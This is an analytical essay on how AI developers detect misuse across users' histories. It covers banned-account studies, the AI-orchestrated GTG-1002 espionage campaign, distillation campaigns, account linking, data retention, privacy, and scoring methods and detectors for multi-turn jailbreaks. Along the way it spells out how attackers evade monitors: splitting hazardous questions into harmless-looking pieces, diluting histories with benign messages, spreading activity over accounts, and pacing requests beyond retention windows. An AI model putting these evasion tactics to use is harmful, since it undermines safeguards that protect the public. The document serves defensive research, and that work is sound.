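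The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues think attackers were increasingly using AI inside their victims' networks, and they report that less skilled users were doing so too. They concede that improved detection may explain some of the rise. The share would rise if Anthropic got better at finding hands-on attackers during the year, even if its users had not changed.

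Technical skill was a poor guide to risk. Its correlation with the risk score, calculated without skill, was only 0.28, so skill accounted for about 8% of the variation in that score. The number of techniques a user employed was no better a guide, with a correlation of 0.27. The least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. Whether someone used the chat window, the programming interface or a coding agent made no measurable difference either.

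Guru and colleagues conclude that orchestration separates high-risk from low-risk users better than skill does. Orchestration here means building software around the model, known as scaffolding, so that it can carry out successive stages of an attack with little human input. Their main example is GTG-1002, a Chinese state-sponsored group that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. It targeted roughly 30 organisations and got into a handful of them, according to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*. The group received the maximum score of 100, even though several low-risk accounts used more than its 30 techniques. It stood out because Claude ran the tools itself and decided what to probe next.

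This is a plausible reading of one case, but the evidence for it is weaker than the figures for skill. ATT&CK has no entry for orchestration, so mapping the 832 accounts to the catalogue could not show how many high-risk and low-risk users relied on orchestration. It may also be becoming less useful as a warning sign. Anthropic's September 2026 report finds that GTG-1002's way of working has spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. It also finds that anyone can download similar scaffolding, which would include legitimate security testers.

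### Why banned accounts cannot give a likelihood ratio

Like the Secret Service studies, a sample of banned accounts can provide, at best, only one of the two numbers needed for a likelihood ratio. It can show what share of dangerous users show the sign, but not what share of legitimate users do. If 67.3% of dangerous users and one in 1,000 legitimate users ask for malware, the ratio is 673. Among professional security researchers, perhaps one in five would ask for it, and the ratio would be about 3.4. Both figures for legitimate users are invented, and a developer couldn't use the study to determine which is closer to the truth.

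Even the 67.3% is a doubtful estimate for dangerous users in general. Anthropic found these accounts through classifiers and investigators that were looking for certain signs, so users who showed those signs were more likely to enter the sample. If the safeguards detect malware well, malware will seem more typical of attackers than it is, and attackers who used Claude in unexpected ways will be missing. These 832 accounts may also behave differently from the few users whom developers fear most.

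Within their sample, Guru and colleagues found some techniques three to five times as common among the highest-risk accounts as among banned accounts generally. That can help an investigator decide which attacker to examine first, but it can't distinguish attackers from everyone else. One of the techniques was connecting to other machines through remote services, which system administrators do every day.

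Research on terrorism shows that a list of warning signs can mislead when it is based only on offenders. *The Base Rate Study* (Clemmow, Schumann and colleagues, 2020) compared 125 lone-actor terrorists with a survey of 2,108 people from the general population. The terrorists were more likely to have beliefs that supported crime or violence and to have had contact with extremism, but the general population more often reported stressful circumstances. An analyst who studied only the terrorists could have listed stress as a warning sign, although it was more common in the general population. Some of that difference could come from the method, because the information about the terrorists came from records compiled by other people, which can miss private troubles. Clemmow and colleagues found no single factor that predicted violent extremism.

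An AI developer already has records of its legitimate users, so it doesn't need to recruit strangers and ask them about sensitive matters. It could draw a random sample of accounts and count how many show each warning sign. Because dangerous users are so rare, practically everyone in the sample would be legitimate. The developer would also need separate samples of virologists and security testers, since a sign that is rare in the general population may be routine in their work. This sampling would intrude on users' privacy, because a person or an automated system would have to examine the conversations of people who have given no cause for suspicion.

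In a rough count it published, Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with what it calls adversarial state institutions and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had notable dual-use potential. The count is too small and too loosely described to yield a ratio, but it suggests that a link to such an institution is a weak warning sign on its own.

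### What cyberattacks and biological work leave behind

GTG-1002 carried out its attack largely through Claude. The group had Claude scan networks, collect login credentials and use them to enter further machines, and each action required tool calls that Anthropic could examine. A developer looking for this kind of attack can therefore choose signs from its later, more specific stages. Logs of the tool calls can also identify the victims. Anthropic spent ten days mapping the operation, banned accounts as it found them and notified affected organisations where appropriate.

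Some cyber misuse is harder to see. If someone asks Claude to write malware and then runs it from another computer, the developer can see the malware but not the attack. Two-thirds of the accounts in the study used AI to write malware, so much of what Anthropic observed was preparation, and it could not always tell what happened next.

In biology, the developer learns about laboratory work only through what the user types or uploads, such as a question about a failed experiment, a file of results or a draft report. Anthropic used the labels and descriptions in one group's avian influenza sequencing data to infer that the group probably had the virus. Such clues depend on the user needing help. The rocket builders in Yemen revealed their test because it had gone wrong, but a biologist whose experiment works may have no reason to mention it.

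The last sign of a biological project could therefore appear months before any harm, when the user is asking questions that many legitimate scientists also ask. A developer can't wait for a biological equivalent of lateral movement, so it has to rely on earlier and more common signs, such as a sensitive subject together with a gradual move towards practical work. These signs may be spread over many conversations.

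## Linking conversations and accounts to one person

A developer has to work out which conversations belong to the same person before it can add up warning signs across them or use that person's history in any other way. In *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025), another version of their paper on covert misuse, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues acknowledge that their defence assumes a stable identifier, such as an account.

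A developer can mistake one person for several users and so underestimate how dangerous that person is. Suppose someone shows six independent warning signs, each with a likelihood ratio of 4. Together they multiply the odds that this person is dangerous by 4,096 ($4^6$). If three signs appear on one account and three on another, the developer sees two users and multiplies the odds for each by only 64.

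The opposite error, merging several people into one, causes false alarms. The classifier in the earlier example had about a 39% chance of wrongly flagging a user who sends 500 messages. If twenty such people share an account, the chance of wrongly flagging the account rises above 99.99%. Merging can also make unrelated questions look like one person's plan. For example, a novelist researching a hospital hack and a network engineer who share an account could together look like a single attacker. A dangerous user on a busy shared account may also go unnoticed among everyone else's requests.

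### Five ways to link activity

Developers can link activity by account, organisation, payment method, device or network address. All five methods sometimes link different people or fail to link one person's activity, even when nobody is trying to deceive the developer.

| Link | How it splits one person | How it merges several people |
|---|---|---|
| Account | Someone has one account for work and another at home | A small laboratory shares a login |
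| Organisation | A consultant works in three clients' workspaces | A whole university department counts as one customer |
| Payment method | Someone changes banks | A company card pays for a team |
| Device | Someone uses a phone and a laptop | Students take turns on a library computer |
| Network address | Someone works at home, in an office and on trains | A campus network gives thousands of people the same public address |

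Some people also deliberately use several accounts or providers. Unless companies share information, a developer can link only the accounts on its own service.

In a biological case in Anthropic's September 2026 report, one customer of a reseller used Claude to write a grant application for work on orthopoxviruses (the group that includes smallpox). The customer spent about an hour on it, using an account shared by more than a dozen unrelated customers. That account exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days, so a score for the whole account would have mixed that hour with other customers' work. In a cyber case, criminals stole a company's API key, the credential its software used to reach an AI model, and ran further attacks with it for about three weeks, so judging that activity by the key alone would have meant blaming the company.

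Combining links gives stronger evidence, because two accounts that use the same card and the same device probably belong to one person or household. Each link is weaker the more people share it. A shared network address is good evidence in a house with three residents but almost worthless on a campus with 20,000. A developer can reasonably use a weak link to decide which accounts to examine together, but it needs a much stronger one before holding one account's owner responsible for what another account did.

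### Users of another company's product

Many people reach a model through an app another company has built on it. The model's developer then sees a single customer, although thousands of people may be using the app. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, the owner of an app with thousands of public users describes a warning addressed to the app as a whole. Another contributor suggests sending a user ID with each request so that OpenAI can tell whose requests broke the rules.

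OpenAI now calls this ID a safety identifier. The intermediary attaches this string of characters to every request and keeps it the same for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* advises intermediaries to create it by hashing the person's username or email address. Hashing always turns the same input into the same string, but people can't easily recover the input from the string, so OpenAI can connect a person's requests without learning their name. For visitors who have not logged in, the intermediary can send a session ID instead, but if that ID changes at the next visit, the visitor will look like a new person.

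The identifier matters most when some of an app's users ask for dangerous material. OpenAI sorts requests to GPT-5 by risk, and an organisation that repeatedly sends high-risk requests gets errors and a warning email. If the requests continue, usually for more than seven days, the whole organisation loses access to the model. With identifiers, OpenAI can block the individual instead, which it currently does for suspicious activity in biology and chemistry. OpenRouter, which sells access to many companies' models through one interface, warns its customers that requests without a user ID all reach the model's provider under one identity. A block that one person triggers can then affect everybody on the account.

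OpenAI recommends safety identifiers but does not require them, and it depends on the intermediary to supply them correctly. OpenAI will see one user as many if an app generates a new ID at every visit, or many users as one if the app sends the same ID for everybody. The identifiers also do not carry over between OpenAI's interfaces, so a company that offers both text and live voice has to send the same value separately for each. Even careful companies may give the same person different IDs. Vercel, another intermediary, accepts either a hashed internal ID or a random one, so OpenAI may be unable to tell that someone uses two different apps. A reseller that hides its customers from the developer has no reason to identify them honestly.

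### Finding groups of accounts

When identifiers fail to link accounts, a developer can look for accounts that behave alike. Researchers developed this approach to find coordinated campaigns on social media. *TeleTwin* (2026), a study of Telegram, describes how earlier researchers linked accounts that shared unexpectedly similar content or acted almost simultaneously, such as groups of pages that posted the same web links within a short time. Language models make the content harder to match, because every message in a campaign can be a new paraphrase or translation.

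Luo, Shen and Wu (2025), in *LPDetective*, look for repeated wording in conversations with chatbots. They measure the distance between two messages $s_1$ and $s_2$ as

$$d(s_1,s_2)=\frac{\mathrm{lev}(s_1,s_2)}{\max(|s_1|,|s_2|)},$$

where $\mathrm{lev}$ is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one message into the other, and the denominator is the length of the longer message. They group messages that are close together and write a pattern to match future ones. On data from Microsoft's Bing Copilot, the method found 93.4% of the messages that Bing's own rules had labelled as automated. One of its groups consisted of requests to plan an advertising campaign for one Amazon product after another. The method suits software that fills in a template, and would do much worse against someone who rewords every request.

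Anthropic's Clio groups conversations by meaning. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe it as a way to study how people use Claude without staff reading the conversations. A model first summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Another model turns the summary into an embedding, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings. The k-means algorithm then sorts the embeddings into clusters, and a model writes a title and short description for each. In ordinary runs, Clio discards any cluster with too few accounts or conversations, and a model removes descriptions that still contain private information. In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94% to the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49.

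When Anthropic uses Clio to look for misuse, it drops the minimum cluster size and the final privacy check, and lets a few authorised staff trace results back to individual accounts. One run revealed many accounts asking for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single conversation broke Anthropic's rules, but staff investigated the accounts and removed them as a coordinated network. Tamkin and colleagues do not ban anyone automatically for appearing in a suspicious cluster, because it may contain innocent users. They also warn that Clio is not useful for finding a single example of extreme misuse. This is a serious limitation for detecting catastrophic misuse, because someone planning a biological attack may be the only person asking for that combination of things.

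Clio analyses conversations in batches after they have taken place. Brown, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, cluster requests as they arrive. Their monitor gives each request a suspicion score and compares its embedding $e_t$ with the average embedding $c_j$ of each existing cluster. It chooses the closest cluster,

$$j^{\star}=\arg\max_j \langle e_t,c_j\rangle,$$

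where the inner product $\langle e_t,c_j\rangle$ is larger for more similar meanings. If even the best match is poor, the request starts a new cluster. Comparing a request with a limited number of clusters is much faster than comparing it with every earlier conversation. When the highest suspicion scores in a cluster add up to more than a set threshold, a language model reads those conversations together and decides whether to refuse the new request. The monitor can therefore connect the parts of an attack without establishing who sent them.

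In tests, it caught cyberattacks spread over several accounts about 30% earlier than a monitor that read one conversation at a time, and it caused almost no delay for about 99% of traffic. But the traffic was simulated, with at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one. The advantage shrank as the harmless traffic grew, and a popular chatbot would have far more harmless traffic than the tests did.

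Accounts can also behave alike for innocent reasons. *The Limits of Query Monitoring against Distributed Model Extraction* (2026) describes a detector of coordinated accounts that raised no false alarms in 960 windows drawn from 24 weeks of traffic. But when the researchers spread a legitimate evaluation of a model over several accounts, the detector flagged it 97% of the time with ten accounts and 42% of the time with three. It might also flag a class of students working through the same assignment.

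### The distillation campaigns

The largest groups of accounts that Anthropic has disclosed were used to try to copy Claude through distillation, which means training one model on the answers of a stronger one. Distillation is common when the stronger model's owner permits it. In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accuses three Chinese companies, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of distilling Claude without permission through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts and more than 16 million exchanges. None of the three had responded publicly when TechInformed reported the accusation.

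Anthropic linked DeepSeek's accounts through synchronised traffic, identical usage patterns and shared payment methods. Moonshot used hundreds of accounts of different types, which made them harder to recognise as one operation. Anthropic traced them to the company by matching request metadata with the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. For MiniMax, Anthropic compared the timing of the traffic with the company's published product plans.

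Even with this much evidence, Anthropic could not treat a group of accounts as one actor. One reselling network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once and mixed the copying with requests from unrelated customers. Later in 2026, Anthropic banned nearly 5,000 accounts that it attributed to Alibaba, and the traffic quickly moved to a second group. Some accounts in that group also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, because the companies used the same reseller. The shared infrastructure therefore did not prove that one company was responsible for all the requests.

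Catastrophic misuse could involve far less traffic. The 24,000 accounts averaged about 670 exchanges each, and the campaigns stood out because so many accounts were used for the same purpose. One person who asked a few hundred biology questions from two accounts would produce no comparable pattern. The distillation cases are good evidence that developers can find large coordinated operations, but little evidence of how often they could connect one careful person's accounts.

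### How long the records last

To link activity over time, a developer needs account records, the time of each request, and the conversations or something derived from them. How long it can keep the conversations depends on the product and the customer. Since June 2026, Anthropic has kept prompts and answers for its most capable models, such as Claude Fable 5, for at least 30 days on every platform. It then deletes them automatically unless they are part of a safety investigation or the law requires it to keep them. When a commercial customer deletes a conversation, Anthropic removes it from its storage within 30 days. In 2025, OpenAI also deleted abuse-monitoring logs for its API within 30 days by default, while Google kept Gemini API prompts for 55 days.

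Anthropic can keep a conversation much longer if an automated system flags it as a violation. It can keep the text for up to two years and the safety scores for up to seven, for both consumers and commercial customers.

A 30-day retention limit could defeat a detector that looks for slow projects. If someone asks one mildly suspicious question every six weeks, no 30-day window contains two of them. Keeping flagged content longer does not solve this, because a mildly suspicious question may never trigger a flag. The weak signs that the detector needs to combine are therefore the most likely to be deleted. A developer could keep a score or a short summary after deleting the text. That would intrude less on privacy, but a reviewer could no longer check whether the score was fair.

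Some customers have zero data retention contracts, under which the developer stores none of their conversations. Banks, hospitals and law firms have reason to want them. A classifier can still screen each request as it arrives, but the developer builds up no history. Anthropic found that a platform serving dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists, had used a zero-retention service that hid the content of their work. After Anthropic banned the associated accounts, the platform's users continued to reach Claude through zero-retention partners.

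By default, Anthropic's new 30-day rule ends zero retention for its most capable models, though Anthropic lets some organisations keep it. Anthropic says that when customers buy Claude through Amazon Bedrock or Google's Agent Platform, the retained data stays with Amazon or Google. The records may therefore be outside Anthropic's direct control, which could make it harder to compare one person's activity on two platforms. Some customers resist any retention. InfoQ (2026) describes a Bedrock setting that lets an organisation forbid retention in all accounts except those it has approved.

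Data-protection law limits what developers may keep, even when customers don't object. Under the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation, a company needs a legal basis for using personal data, may collect only what it needs for its purpose, and must delete the data once it no longer needs it for that purpose. The regulation sets no fixed retention period, so each developer has to justify its own. Hashing the data does not remove these duties if someone can still connect the hash to a person. Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists combating fraud and abuse as one of its grounds for using personal data, separate from consent and legal obligations.

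### The privacy objection

Almost everyone whose conversations a developer links is innocent, and a linked history reveals more about them than the separate conversations do. Someone might ask about a symptom one week, a divorce the next and a dispute with a named employer after that. Each conversation might be anonymous enough on its own, but together they could identify the person and expose things they have told nobody else.

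Developers reply partly by saying that they keep data only briefly, which limits how much a thief, a court or a curious employee could obtain. But deleting the data also removes the history that the detector needs.

Another reply is that software can summarise conversations so that people do not have to read them. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) tested how well this protects privacy by attacking a local copy of Clio, which Anthropic now calls Anthropic Insights. Starting with a fictional patient's age, gender and one symptom, the researchers recovered the medical history from up to 65% of the test conversations. They did not attack Anthropic's live system, and fewer conversations were vulnerable when Clio processed more at once. In August 2026 Anthropic announced a pilot that lets outside researchers study data from Clio, and reported that independent testers could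 not identify any user in an audit. Annamalai and colleagues think the audit assumed too weak an attacker, because outside researchers or their acquaintances could have the motive and means to extract private details.

Their attack targets the summaries that Anthropic shares with outsiders. When Anthropic searches for misuse, it removes some of Clio's protections so that it can find the accounts responsible. Users' privacy then depends mainly on restrictions on who can read their conversations. Tamkin and colleagues say that only a few designated staff can read flagged conversations, in a secure environment, but users cannot check this.

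Better identification would help a developer avoid mistaking one person for several or several people for one, but it would further reduce users' privacy. OpenAI tells companies that build on its models that requiring a credit card or ID card lowers the risk of misuse, and Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues suggest stronger identity or payment checks to make disposable accounts harder to obtain. Applying these checks to everyone would mean collecting identity documents from millions of innocent people and excluding people who have none. Anthropic instead requires some users to verify their identity after it detects signs of abuse, such as unauthorised resale, and bans accounts that fail. Most users therefore don't have to submit documents, but neither would someone whose separate accounts all look ordinary.

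## Scoring a user's whole history for signs of misuse

Once a developer has linked a person's conversations, it needs a way to judge them together. Brown and colleagues illustrate the difficulty with fraudsters who applied for remote jobs under false identities and used a language model at each step of recruitment, for example to write cover letters and answer interview questions. Many honest applicants ask for the same help. A developer could score such a user's history in three ways.

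The simplest is to judge each message alone. A classifier gives each message $x_i$ a suspicion score $s(x_i)$, and the developer flags the user if any score passes a threshold $\tau$:

$$\max_i s(x_i) > \tau.$$

A request for a cover letter would never pass, however many of them the user made.

The developer can instead judge the last $k$ messages together. If the user has sent $q$ messages so far, a classifier $F$ takes the most recent ones as a single input, and the developer flags the user if

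$$F(x_{q-k+1},\dots,x_q) > \tau.$$

This method could flag a user who requests cover letters for three different names in one afternoon, but it leaves out older messages. Brown and colleagues assume that a message takes up about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) and that the classifier can handle about 32,000 at once, or roughly 30 messages. If a user's suspicious requests are more than 30 messages apart, the classifier never processes two of them together.

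The remaining method keeps a buffer of the $m$ most suspicious messages from the whole history. Writing $x_{(1)}$ for the message with the highest score, $x_{(2)}$ for the next and so on, the developer flags the user if

$$F(x_{(1)},\dots,x_{(m)}) > \tau.$$

When a new message arrives, the system scores it alone and adds it to the buffer if it scores higher than the lowest-scoring message there. A message from four months ago stays in the buffer as long as few later messages score higher. The method needs only one extra model call, and because the buffer rarely changes, the system can reuse much of its earlier computation. Its weakness is that messages still enter the buffer based on their individual scores. Brown and colleagues assume that harmful requests look somewhat more suspicious than most harmless ones, on average. The fraudsters' cover letters might not, and the buffer would then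 fill with other messages.

### How Brown and colleagues tested the buffer

To test these methods, Brown and colleagues needed questions that a dangerous user would have reason to split up. They started from WMDP, a public set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge. Those questions were too tame for the purpose, since Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet answered more than 99.9% of them. The researchers therefore built a harder set:

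1. GPT-4.1 rewrote the WMDP questions to make them more dangerous while keeping the topic.
2. The researchers kept a question only if three capable models (DeepSeek-V3, Qwen3 and GPT-4.1) chose the same answer. This agreement served in place of an answer key.
3. They kept only questions that Claude Sonnet refused.
4. They kept only questions that two weaker models, Qwen2.5-7B and Mixtral-8x22B, got wrong in at least four of five runs.

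The paper's main text reports 4,800 candidate questions, of which 4,042 passed the agreement check, 1,227 passed the refusal check, and 50 remained as the final biology questions. An appendix instead reports 7,500 candidates over three rounds, of which 57 survived, and removing 7 near-duplicates left 50. On either count, about one candidate in a hundred survived. The researchers made 15 cybersecurity questions in the same way.

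Qwen2.5-7B then split both the questions and a set of ordinary WMDP questions into harmless-looking pieces, and the detector had to tell which pieces came from which set. This is hard because even the "safe" pieces come from questions about hazardous subjects.

Brown and colleagues report the results as AUC, the area under the curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate at every threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen harmful item scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. AUC does not depend on how rare harmful items are, so when they are very rare, most of the items a detector flags can be harmless even if its AUC is high.

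Llama Guard 3, a small safety classifier from Meta, reached an AUC of only 0.60 when it judged the pieces of a split question one at a time, compared with 0.71 on jailbreak prompts. After the researchers trained it on a fifth of the data, the figures rose to 0.76 for the pieces and 0.89 for jailbreaks. A developer would rarely have such good training data, because these examples came from the same attack method that the classifier then faced. In the internal activations of a Llama model, jailbreak prompts lay close to the refused questions, while the pieces lay mostly among the harmless ones. Splitting a question into more pieces made them look even more harmless.

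To test whole histories, the researchers simulated users who had each sent between 10 and 400 messages. Legitimate users sent only harmless messages, while each message from a dangerous user had a fixed probability of being harmful. The trained Llama Guard selected up to 30 messages for the buffer, and either that classifier or the larger Llama 3 model judged them together.

| Model that makes the judgement | AUC, one message at a time | AUC, with the buffer |
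|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 (8 billion parameters), trained on split tasks | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| Llama 3 (70 billion parameters) | 0.71 | 0.86 |

The left column measures how well a model ranks messages and the right column how well it ranks users, so the two are not strictly comparable. The larger model was worse than the small one at judging single messages but clearly better at judging thirty of them together. Having all the messages available seems to help little unless the model can also identify what they have in common. Both models date from 2024, and a current one would probably do better.

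We can estimate the buffer's value from the AUC of 0.76. If harmful and harmless scores follow bell curves of the same width, this AUC means that harmful messages score about one standard deviation higher on average. If a user has sent 400 messages, of which 10 are harmful, the last 30 would contain fewer than one harmful message on average, while the 30 most suspicious would contain about three. The buffer therefore helps, but the model still has to recognise a dangerous project from about three harmful messages mixed in with 27 harmless ones.

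Precision suffers as the harmful share of a history shrinks. These are the figures when Brown and colleagues set the threshold to catch 90% of the harmful items:

| Harmful share of messages | Precision, one message at a time | Precision, with the buffer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 15.6% | 18.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 1.5% | 13.0% |
| 1 in 400 | 0.4% | 18.4% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.3% | 13.9% |
| 1 in 4,000 | under 0.1% | 17.4% |

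In the first three rows, precision for single messages is only about one and a half times the harmful share, so the flags are hardly better than a random draw. Precision with the buffer stays roughly level, which Brown and colleagues count as a success, but more than four in five of its flags are wrong in every row. (The paper labels the share of wrong flags "FPR", although the false-positive rate is a different quantity.) The researchers also report that adding harmless messages to dilute a history can greatly increase the false positives of every classifier they tried.

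The bottom row gives reason to doubt the buffer's steady precision. If these histories were also at most 400 messages long, fewer than one in ten dangerous users would have sent any harmful messages. A detector could then catch 90% of the dangerous users only by flagging nearly everyone, and its precision would equal the share of simulated users labelled dangerous. The histories may have been longer in this part of the test. If they weren't, the steady precision is little evidence that the buffer can find a few harmful messages among thousands.

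The simulated users' messages are also drawn at random, which could bias the result in either direction. A dangerous user in the benchmark sends unrelated harmful pieces, whereas the messages from a real project would be related and might be easier to recognise. Real legitimate users can also be more focused than the simulated ones, who send a mixture of harmless pieces; a virologist, for example, may spend months on one pathogen. The benchmark is good evidence that a buffer can beat judging messages one by one, but it doesn't estimate how many real scientists the buffer would flag.

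### Adding up evidence from many sessions

A model that judges a buffer returns a verdict without showing how much each message counted. Likelihood ratios make the reasoning explicit. Suppose the odds that a user is dangerous start at one to a million, and a warning sign appears in 20% of dangerous users' sessions but only 1% of legitimate users' sessions. Its likelihood ratio is 20. If the sessions are independent, $n$ appearances give

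$$\text{odds after} = \frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000} \times 20^{\,n}.$$

| Sessions with the sign | Odds that the user is dangerous |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1,000,000 |
| 1 | 1 to 50,000 |
| 2 | 1 to 2,500 |
| 3 | 1 to 125 |
| 4 | about 1 to 6 |
| 5 | about 3 to 1 |

A sign that means almost nothing when it appears once is enough, after five appearances, to make it more likely than not that the user is dangerous. This is the main reason to keep a history.

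The table counts only the sessions in which the sign appeared. A session without it is weak evidence of innocence, because 80% of dangerous sessions lack the sign, compared with 99% of legitimate ones, a ratio of about 0.81. If the five appearances came in 25 sessions, the other twenty would lower the odds to about 1 to 22. A dangerous user who showed the sign in 20% of sessions would reach even odds after about 32 sessions. A developer that counted only the sessions with the sign would become more and more suspicious of its heaviest users.

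Assuming independence causes a much larger error. Suppose the sign is a detailed question about growing a virus. It might appear in 1% of legitimate sessions because one legitimate user in a hundred is a virologist who asks such questions in every session, and the rest never do. Suppose also that 20% of dangerous users ask in every session and the rest never do. The first appearance still multiplies the odds by 20, but the next four add nothing, because anyone who asks once, dangerous or not, will ask again. After five sessions the odds are 1 to 50,000. Multiplying the ratios as if they were independent would overstate the odds by a factor of 160,000 ($20^4$).

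The correct calculation takes each sign in the light of the earlier ones. If $e_i$ is what the developer observes in session $i$, the combined ratio is

$$\prod_{i=1}^{n}\frac{P(e_i \mid e_1,\dots,e_{i-1},D)}{P(e_i \mid e_1,\dots,e_{i-1},L)},$$

with $D$ and $L$ for dangerous and legitimate users as before. Repetition can even count in someone's favour. If every dangerous user asked in a random fifth of their sessions, while the virologists asked in all of theirs, each repeat after the first would divide the odds by five. Five sessions in a row would then leave the odds at about 1 to 31 million, lower than before the first question.

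Data on another kind of harm show that real warning signs cluster strongly. *Measuring Risk, Not Harm* (2026) looks for features of chatbot responses that could harm users psychologically, in 6,237 responses from 705 conversations. Different features appeared in the same response 3.6 to 15.3 times as often as they would if they were independent, and a feature found in one response was also more likely than usual to appear in the next. The study covers turns within a conversation, but a person's job or research project could similarly cause warning signs to recur across sessions.

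A detector that looks only at repetition cannot distinguish the virologist from the attacker. *Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports a check on users' behaviour that ignores the content of their messages. On 100 artificial conversations of 7 to 12 turns, it flagged 40 of the 50 hostile ones and 25 of the 50 harmless ones, so a hostile conversation was only 1.6 times as likely to be flagged as a harmless one. A set of fixed rules flagged 23 of the hostile conversations and none of the harmless ones. The paper recommends passing the behavioural check's output to a language model as one signal among others.

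Some detectors limit the effect of repetition by letting old evidence fade. *HRGuard* (2026), which looks for users who try to get help with manipulating a partner or friend, gives each turn a risk score and adds it to a decaying total. Its default settings raise an alarm when one turn reaches 5 or the total reaches 6. A common form of such a total is

$$c_t = \lambda c_{t-1} + r_t,$$

where $r_t$ is the new score and $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, is the share of the old total that remains. With a $\lambda$ of one half, a user whose every turn scored 2 would approach a total of 4 and never reach 6. That would spare a virologist whose work is mildly alarming all year. It would equally spare a patient attacker whose requests were just as mild, so decay only helps if dangerous users tend to be in more of a hurry than scientists.

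Averaging the scores is worse, because ten alarming messages among 400 barely change the average. *Cognitive Firewall* (2026) cites an analysis that found averaging the risk of each turn to be inherently insufficient.

A developer would do better to score each new sign by how much it adds to what the developer already knows about the user. A virologist's hundredth question about growing the same virus adds almost nothing, however high the classifier scores it, while a first question about something the virologist's work doesn't require adds more. To judge this, the developer has to compare the user with other virologists and with the user's own past behaviour. It also has to count different kinds of sign separately, as a capability inventory does for the components of a harmful project.

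### Detectors that follow a single conversation

Several detectors published in 2026 also accumulate evidence, but only within one conversation. Most of their test cases are multi-turn jailbreaks, in which someone leads a model by small steps towards an answer it would have refused at the start.

Albrethsen, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *DeepContext*, describe a detector with a running memory. A small language model turns each user message into an embedding $e_t$, and a recurrent network (one that feeds its own last state back in as an input) combines it with the memory $h_{t-1}$ from the previous turns:

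$$h_t = \mathrm{RNN}(h_{t-1}, e_t).$$

A classifier then evaluates the updated memory together with the latest message. The system doesn't reprocess the old text, so it takes only about 19 milliseconds per turn. Albrethsen and colleagues at the company Highflame trained it on 437,058 conversations and tested it on 210 multi-turn jailbreaks and 800 harmless conversations. It had a recall of 83% and a precision of 86%, and flagged attacks after 4.24 turns on average. The best of nine rival products had a recall of 60%.

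These figures imply that it wrongly flagged about 28 of the 800 harmless conversations, or 3.5%, for a likelihood ratio of about 24. The precision looks high mainly because a fifth of the test conversations were attacks. Albrethsen and colleagues attribute some of the false alarms to complicated but innocent conversations in which the model operates other software. A programmer who works this way every day could collect several flags in a month. A developer that multiplied the likelihood ratios of those flags would repeat the mistake it made with the virologist.

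The study also suggests that giving a detector more text may not be enough. Albrethsen and colleagues gave four language models either the whole conversation or just the last five turns. None did better with the whole conversation, and three did worse, apparently because harmless material diluted the warning signs. Models can now take in very long inputs, which removes much of the reason for a 30-message limit, but a developer may still get better results by selecting the relevant messages.

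Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, follow what the user has obtained. Their detector, TurnGate, examines each answer before the user receives it and asks whether it would complete the information needed for a harmful goal $g$. The turn at which it should step in is

$$t^{*} = \min\{t : \mathrm{Suff}(x_t, g) = 1\},$$

where $x_t$ is the conversation so far, including the answer awaiting delivery, and $\mathrm{Suff}$ equals 1 when the information is enough for a capable person to act on. The same questions can therefore be dangerous in one conversation and safe in another, if the model gave only general answers in the second.

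Shen and colleagues trained and tested TurnGate on artificial conversations about chemistry and cybersecurity, 8,000 harmful and 8,000 harmless. The harmless ones used similar technical language. On the test portion, TurnGate stopped 41.4% of the harmful conversations at exactly the right turn and 40.9% too early, and missed 17.7%. It interrupted 16.6% of the harmless conversations. Llama Guard interrupted almost no harmless conversations, but it missed 99.8% of the harmful ones. Another version of the detector, trained only on whether a whole conversation was harmful, missed 8.9% but interrupted 39% of the harmless conversations.

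TurnGate did less well outside its training. When Shen and colleagues trained it only on chemistry, it missed half of the harmful cybersecurity conversations. An automated attacker that could change its approach after a block succeeded 26% of the time in its first round of attempts and nearly 68% with five rounds. A block ends the conversation, and TurnGate starts the next one with no record of it. A stateful monitor could treat five blocked attempts by one user as evidence about that user.

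Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PsychoPass*, mostly set the content aside and study the shape of a conversation's path. They turn each message into an embedding $v_i$, so that a conversation of $N$ messages becomes a series of points. From these they calculate measures such as the total distance travelled, the distance from start to finish, and the ratio of the two, which is close to 1 if the conversation heads straight for its goal:

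$$L=\sum_{i=1}^{N-1}\lVert v_{i+1}-v_i\rVert,\qquad D=\lVert v_N-v_1\rVert,\qquad \eta \approx \frac{D}{L}.$$

Ozmen and Majumdar's 7,525 conversations were all attacks on language models, and the task was to predict which would succeed. The first AUC was 0.99, nearly all of it due to conversation length. Failed attacks always ran to the limit of eight turns, while successful ones stopped after 3.3 on average, so a detector could do almost perfectly just by counting turns. When Ozmen and Majumdar compared only the first six turns of conversations that lasted that long, the AUC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. With only the first two turns, it was 0.61.

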